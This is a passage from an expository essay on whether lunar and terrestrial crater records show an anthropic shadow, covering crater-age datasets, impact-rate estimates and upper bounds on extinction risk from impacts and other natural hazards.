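Another set of lunar ages does not rely on rock abundance. Terada and colleagues (2020) counted small craters on and around 59 lunar craters at least 20 km wide. Six to nine of the 59 had nearly the same density of small craters as Copernicus, which suggested a shower of asteroids about 800 million years ago.

Bottke and colleagues converted these counts into ages, using the sample age of Copernicus as the reference. They checked their estimates for two other craters against ages from Apollo 15 samples. They got 1,510 ± 140 Myr for Aristillus, compared with 1,400 ± 60 Myr from the samples, and 1,930 ± 190 Myr for Autolycus, compared with 1,940 ± 10 Myr. Their ages also show that the rate of large impacts rose two- to threefold about 300 Ma. This is the best lunar support for the 2019 result because the choice between a power law and an exponential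 doesn't affect it, but it still depends on the assumption that the rate of small impacts was constant.

The two lunar datasets differ on older craters. Bottke and colleagues date seven large craters to between 760 and 820 Ma, but only two of them, Copernicus and Das, appear in the 2019 list, which gives Das an age of 657 Myr. Either the counts give the wrong ages for the other five, or craters of that age can lose so many boulders that the rock-abundance survey misses them. In the second case, the survey would understate the older impact rate and exaggerate the rise.

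Bottke and colleagues trace the shower to the breakup of an asteroid at least 100 km across, whose largest remaining piece is the asteroid Eulalia. The breakup happened next to a resonance with Jupiter, where an asteroid orbits the Sun three times for each of Jupiter's orbits and Jupiter's repeated pull can send it onto a path that crosses those of the inner planets. In their simulations, about three-quarters of the fragments entered the resonance over some 150 Myr. Some entered immediately, while others drifted in slowly because asteroids give off absorbed sunlight unevenly as heat, which gradually changes their orbits.

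To estimate how many fragments hit Earth, the team used simulations of 61,065 objects that entered the resonance, of which 257 struck the planet. They assumed the Moon received one-twentieth as many impacts. On average, the largest object to hit Earth would have been about 8 km across, close to the size of the one that made Chicxulub. The predicted lunar impacts roughly match the seven craters, although Copernicus requires a larger object than the average shower would deliver. The team based this comparison on the most favourable of five scenarios, so it shows only that the breakup could have caused the shower. Earth's craters are unlikely to show whether it did, because erosion during the later glaciations probably destroyed nearly all those from 800 Ma.

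### Glass beads and returned samples

Large impacts also melt rock, and droplets of the melt cool into tiny glass beads that laboratories can date directly. Culler and colleagues (2000) inferred from the ages of beads in Apollo samples that impacts rose by a factor of 3.7 ± 1.2 over the past 400 million years. Bead ages from several Apollo sites also cluster near 800 million years, and the beads' varied chemistry suggests that at least seven impacts made them.

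The rise in the number of beads with recent ages may be misleading. Later impacts destroy old beads, and the Apollo astronauts collected mostly shallow soil, where young ones are more common. Beads can also lose argon, the gas used to date them. When Zellner and Delano (2015) corrected for this loss, the ages became more evenly spread over the past billion years.

Long and colleagues (2022) studied the chemistry of beads returned by China's Chang'e-5 mission and argued that most had travelled less than 150 km and came from craters only 1 to 5 km wide. A set of beads from one site may therefore reflect a few local impacts. Bottke and colleagues add that it is hard to explain how impacts of this size could have stayed more frequent for hundreds of millions of years, because collisions destroy smaller asteroids sooner. They still think the similarities between bead ages and crater ages are difficult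 to dismiss as coincidence or bias.

The mission also returned lava about 2 billion years old. Lagain and colleagues note that its age and the number of craters around the landing site fit a constant impact rate. But a single count averages periods of low and high impact rates, so it could not by itself reveal a change in the rate since the lava cooled.

### Has the recent past been quiet?

Researchers disagree about whether the rate of large impacts rose about 300 Ma or stayed constant, but neither side finds that it has fallen since. The 2019 ages also show no lull closer to the present, with 22 lunar craters dated to the last 100 Myr and 22 to the 100 Myr before that. Among craters at least 20 km wide, five formed in the last 85 Myr, slightly more than the average rate since 291 Ma would predict. Lagain and colleagues suspect that very young craters are overrepresented, so these counts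 are better evidence against a large drop than for a recent increase.

The impact rate may have declined over a longer period. Kirchoff and colleagues (2021) counted small craters on the floors of lunar craters at least 50 km wide and found that the rate of large impacts rose about 2 billion years ago and fell about 1 billion years ago. This would make the last billion years quieter than the billion before, but it would not be evidence of a special lull while animals were evolving.

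If the impact rate did rise about 290 million years ago, the average over the past billion years would understate the recent rate by a factor of about 1.8. This error would come from averaging across the change, and would arise whether or not Earth's history had an anthropic shadow.

The evidence against a recent lull is strongest for fairly small objects. An asteroid about half a kilometre across can make a 10 km lunar crater. Only nine craters in the 2019 list are at least 40 km wide. Five of these formed in the last 300 Myr, but only Tycho in the last 100 Myr. Mazrouei and colleagues found no relationship between the craters' sizes and ages. There is therefore no sign that the larger impacts followed a different history, but nine craters are too few to rule that out.

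## From crater counts to the risk of extinction

The size-frequency distributions of large craters on Earth and the Moon have similar shapes, but determining whether Earth has too few craters overall requires absolute numbers.

### Expected and observed craters on Earth

Mazrouei and colleagues list 18 lunar craters at least 20 km wide from the past 650 million years. They estimate that Earth is hit 20.9 times as often as the Moon, so about 376 ± 84 such craters should have formed on Earth in the same period, but geologists know of only 38. The figure of 376 assumes that an object makes a crater of about the same size on either body. Earth's stronger gravity tends to make craters smaller, so 376 may be too high, but probably not by enough to explain the tenfold difference.

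A shadow with Q = 0.1 would produce a shortage of this size. The team instead thinks the craters are missing because only about 10% of Earth's surface is both stable enough to have kept them and accessible enough for people to have searched it well. As a check, they drew a circle around every known crater at least 5 km wide and assumed that geologists had searched everything inside. Circles with radii of 500 to 650 km covered 9.6% to 13.3% of Earth's surface. This match with the 10% estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose the radii by judgement, aiming for circles that overlapped modestly without spreading over oceans and mountain ranges.

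Crater density on well-studied ground is a better test because it doesn't depend on the 10% figure. Scaled to Earth, the lunar crater record of the past 291 Myr implies 1.7 new craters per million square kilometres every billion years. Earlier counts on cratons in North America, Europe and Australia, covering roughly the past 125 Myr, give about 3. If Q were 0.1, survivors should find only about 0.17. The craton figure is based on few craters, but it would have to be a large overestimate for the true rate to be a tenth of the lunar one.

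Purdue University's *Few, if any, big impact craters remain to be discovered on Earth* (2014) describes a similar comparison for craters wider than 100 km. Brandon Johnson and Timothy Bowling started from an estimate that more than 80 of these had formed in the past 3.5 billion years. They used the ages of Earth's continental and oceanic crust to calculate that about eight could still exist. Geologists had already found six or seven. The model does not include weathering or burial, so eight is a maximum. Even with an average of eight, there would be a 31% chance of finding six or fewer.

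There is no sign of a missing group of craters here. But the total is an insensitive test for an anthropic shadow, because it includes Vredefort and Sudbury, which are so old that life had plenty of time to recover from them.

Stefan Hergarten and Thomas Kenkmann, who also studied smaller craters, concluded that few craters wider than 6 km remain to be found at the surface, but about 340 smaller ones do (University of Freiburg, *Only 340 Craters Left*, 2015). The confirmed total has since grown slowly, from 188 to 198 in Kenkmann's 2021 review, *The terrestrial impact crater record*. But Hergarten and Kenkmann inferred erosion from the surviving craters, so they would have mistaken any loss caused by an anthropic shadow for erosion. Their result therefore doesn't show why the other craters are missing.

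### Most of these impacts were too small

Mazrouei and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a crater is about 20 times as wide as the object that made it. A 20 km crater therefore comes from an object about 1 km across, and humanity would probably survive such an impact. If Q is close to 1 at this size, there is hardly any shadow to find, and everyone should expect the crater records of Earth and the Moon to agree. Ćirković and colleagues' example of an impact that threatens human existence is a collision with an object at least 10 km across. A 10 km object would make a crater about 200 km wide.

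Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, estimated the rate of large impacts without relying on craters. They took 42,721 known asteroids wider than 5 km from the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter, and simulated three copies of each for a billion years. One copy drifted towards the Sun as fast as the recoil from its own heat radiation could push it, one drifted outwards, and one did not drift. Forty-nine copies hit Earth, or about 16 for each full set of asteroids. The rate roughly doubled when they assumed asteroids drift in whichever direction lets them escape the belt.

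The resulting estimate is 16 to 32 impacts per billion years by asteroids wider than 5 km, and 2 to 4 by those wider than 10 km. The larger asteroids would hit once every 250 to 500 Myr, less often than the round figure of once every 100 Myr.

For 5 km objects, both crater records fit this estimate. The Moon should have had 0.8 to 1.6 such impacts in the past billion years, and the 2019 list has one crater of about the right size, the 97 km Copernicus. Earth should have had four to eight in the past 250 Myr, one or two of them on land. Geologists have found three craters of about 100 km from that period. Two of these, Manicouagan and Popigai, are only 85 and 90 km across in the 2019 list, but lowering the threshold to include them raises the expected number by only about half. With Q = 0.1, the expected number on land would be well below one. Impacts by 5 km objects therefore seem to cast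 little shadow, though three craters are a small sample.

### The limit for 10 km objects

If objects at least 10 km across strike Earth every 100 Myr, they strike it ten times per billion years. The Moon takes one hit for every 20 on Earth, so it should receive about 0.5 in that time. The 2019 list has none, since its largest crater is less than half as wide as the crater such an object should leave. Some old craters may be missing from that list, but Bottke and colleagues describe Copernicus as the largest lunar crater of the past 800 to 1,000 Myr.

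Finding no lunar hits is weak evidence when the expected number is 0.5. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which the record would be empty 5% of the time. For random events, that rate gives an average of three hits, since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. Three lunar hits correspond to 60 on Earth, six times the number expected at the assumed rate. The table converts several possible rates into the chance of an impact in an average century.

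| Impacts on Earth per billion years | Expected on the Moon | Chance that the Moon has none | Chance of an impact on Earth per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low asteroid estimate) | 0.1 | 90% | 0.2 in a million |
| 4 (high asteroid estimate) | 0.2 | 82% | 0.4 in a million |
| 10 (once per 100 Myr) | 0.5 | 61% | 1 in a million |
| 60 (95% upper limit) | 3 | 5% | 6 in a million |
| 100 (tenfold shadow) | 5 | 0.7% | 10 in a million |

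If survivors would infer a rate of one impact per 100 Myr from Earth's record, the empty lunar record would be strong evidence against a true rate ten times higher, but it could not rule out one five times higher. The lunar record is less informative if the inferred rate is lower. Ten times the asteroid estimate would be 20 to 40 impacts per billion years on Earth and an average of one or two on the Moon, which would still leave a 14% to 37% chance of no such impacts there.

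The risk of extinction is the chance of an impact multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone. Lunar craters provide no information about the second number. It also can't be taken as 1 − Q, because Q concerns the survival of the line that led to humans, which for most of its history consisted of other animals. Chicxulub left some mammals alive, but people, unlike those mammals, depend on harvests and can store food and plan. If a 10 km impact had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the assumed rate would imply an extinction risk of one in ten million per century, with an upper limit of six in ten million. If it were certain to kill everyone, the upper limit would be six in a million per century.

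### Extrapolating from smaller craters

Smaller craters can give a tighter estimate than an empty record, but this requires an assumption about how quickly craters become rarer with size. The 2019 list has 23 lunar craters at least 20 km wide. If the number falls to a quarter with each doubling of diameter, as in the power law that Strom and colleagues report, craters ten times as wide are a hundred times as rare. The Moon would then receive 0.23 craters of at least 200 km per billion years, and Earth would receive about 4.6 impacts of that size. This is close to the range of 2 to 4 from the asteroid simulation.

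The 2010 paper's caveat about where to begin extrapolating matters for Earth's craters, because the larger ones might already lie in the shadow, but not for lunar craters, which are unaffected by the shadow at any size. The paper's other caveat, that an average can hide changes over time, still applies. If the disputed rise in the impact rate about 290 million years ago is real, the figure of 4.6 increases to roughly 8 for the recent past.

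A 200 km crater also lies well beyond the power law's limit of about 100 km. Another reason for caution is that small and large asteroids tend to leave the belt by different routes. Recoil from the heat they radiate moves small asteroids far enough to reach an escape route at the belt's inner edge, the source of about 80% of Earth's smaller impactors. Large asteroids drift less and often escape through many weak resonances across the belt. In the simulation by Nesvorný and colleagues, about 40% of the impactors wider than 5 km came from the middle and outer belt. The impact rate fell eightfold between diameters of 5 and 10 km, whereas the power law predicts a fourfold drop. Extrapolation from small craters may therefore overstate the danger from the largest asteroids.

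### Looking for the asteroids themselves

Craters record the average rate of impacts over a long past, while telescopes can show whether a particular asteroid will hit Earth in the next century. The anthropic shadow also barely affects telescope observations, because the number of asteroids near Earth today doesn't depend on whether earlier ones hit or missed.

Very few near-Earth asteroids are large enough to matter here. Fernández (2025), in *The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history*, lists three wider than 10 km: Ganymed (38 km), Eros (17 km) and Eric (11 km). A fourth object, Don Quixote (19 km), gives off some gas and may have come from the outer belt or beyond. Fernández puts the number of near-Earth asteroids between about 2 and 10 km wide at 150.

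Infrared surveys make the 2010 paper's hidden population of dark objects less likely, at least for asteroids, because they detect an object's heat, which depends much less on how dark its surface is. The catalogue from NASA's WISE infrared telescope includes 17 near-Earth asteroids at least 5 km wide, eight of them dark. The catalogue is nearly complete down to about 7 km even in the more distant main belt. Multiplying the 17 by published impact probabilities gives 22 to 26 impacts per billion years, which is within the simulation's range.

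In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, Toby Ord put the chance of a hit by an asteroid wider than 10 km at about 1 in 1.5 million for an average century. His figure for the next hundred years was below 1 in 150 million, because surveys had found more than 99% of these asteroids. He estimated that the surveys had found about 95% of asteroids 1 to 10 km across.

Comets are the main gap in the asteroid surveys and in the simulation by Nesvorný and colleagues, which doesn't include them. Surveys can't list comets on very long orbits in advance, because these comets spend nearly all their time far beyond the planets. Lunar craters do include comet impacts, so the Moon still provides a limit for large comets that asteroid surveys can't. Comets often arrive faster than asteroids, which lowers the Earth–Moon impact ratio to about 15 at 30 km/s. At that ratio, the upper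 limit of three lunar hits corresponds to 45 on Earth, or 4.5 in a million per century.

### Published estimates of extinction risk

Ord estimated the overall risk of existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over the next century. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction because it includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The estimate equals the chance of a 10 km impact at a rate of one per 100 Myr, before any allowance for survivors. It is below the lunar upper limit, so the crater counts are not a reason to raise it.

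*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead uses our species' survival for about 200,000 years to limit how high the combined rate of extinction from all natural causes could be. Thomas explains that if the annual risk were 7 in 100,000, the chance of surviving this long would be $e^{-14}$, or about one in a million. If it were one in 100 million, survival would be almost certain. Our survival therefore favours the lower rate by about a million to one.

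An annual risk of 7 in 100,000 is about 0.7% per century. The 95% threshold, which is fairer to compare with the lunar limit, gives about 0.15% per century. This is 250 times the lunar limit of six in a million for large impacts. Human history is a much shorter record than a billion years of lunar craters, but it covers every natural hazard at once and lets us estimate extinction risk directly, without guessing how deadly each hazard is.

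Unlike the lunar record, though, it depends on our own survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that a species may need a long time to develop before anyone can study its past, so all observers would find a long history of survival. They therefore tested the bound by taking as given that humans had survived long enough to become observers. In the extreme case where this took the whole 200,000 years, every extinction rate fits the evidence equally well, so the bound disappears.

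Thomas objects that the calculation should not take for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, because this is evidence of a low extinction rate. Once humans have survived to the present, the chance that they have become observers by now is the same whatever the extinction rate was. Including all the evidence therefore multiplies the support for every rate by the same factor, which restores the original bound. Thomas rejects the shadow in general by the same reasoning. Someone who treats survival as given would not accept that reasoning, but could still use the lunar limit for impacts alone.

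### Hazards the Moon cannot check

Supervolcanoes are the most important natural hazard without a lunar record. Ord put their existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, a hundred times the figure for impacts. Ćirković and colleagues note that some researchers blame supervolcanism for the extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 251 million years ago, which killed up to 96% of species other than bacteria. Eruptions on Earth leave no record on the Moon, and another planet's volcanoes would reveal little about the rate here because they depend on that planet's interior. The 2010 paper identifies the underlying hazard as the distribution of geophysical hot spots that could produce such eruptions. Estimating a rate from that distribution requires a model of how often hot spots erupt, and the obvious way to calibrate the model is with past eruptions. Thomas's argument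 therefore matters more for supervolcanoes than for impacts, because there is no second record to use instead.

Exploding stars are easier to check, since astronomers can count them in other galaxies. The 2010 paper accepts that this reduces the bias.

Vacuum decay is the extreme case. It is a hypothetical event in which empty space would collapse into a more stable state, and the change would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Physicists have asked whether a particle collider could trigger it. Hut and Rees argued in 1983 that cosmic rays already strike Earth and the Moon with far more energy than colliders could produce in the near future, and that both bodies have survived this for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reject the appeal to survival because vacuum decay on the Moon would have destroyed Earth as well, so any observers would find both intact, however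 dangerous the collisions were.

They make the same objection to a later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider. The objection is weaker for another feared accident, in which a collision creates a tiny black hole that swallows the body it falls into. If this had happened to the Moon alone, people might still have evolved on Earth and noticed the result.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets as evidence that survival could not distort in this way. If vacuum decay or similar catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could intervene. Earth, which formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, would then be surprisingly late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes occur at most once per billion years on average, or a chance of at most one in ten million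 per century. This limit covers natural events, but it also helps to estimate the risk from colliders. Ćirković and colleagues accept Hut and Rees's point that any conceivable collider would produce far fewer risky collisions than nature does, so a collider should add only a small fraction to a natural risk that is already low.

Thomas thinks Tegmark and Bostrom didn't need to use planet ages. Their method implies, at 95% confidence, that these catastrophes occur on average no more than once every 2.5 billion years. Simply treating the 13.7 billion years without one as evidence gives a stricter limit of one every 4.5 billion years.
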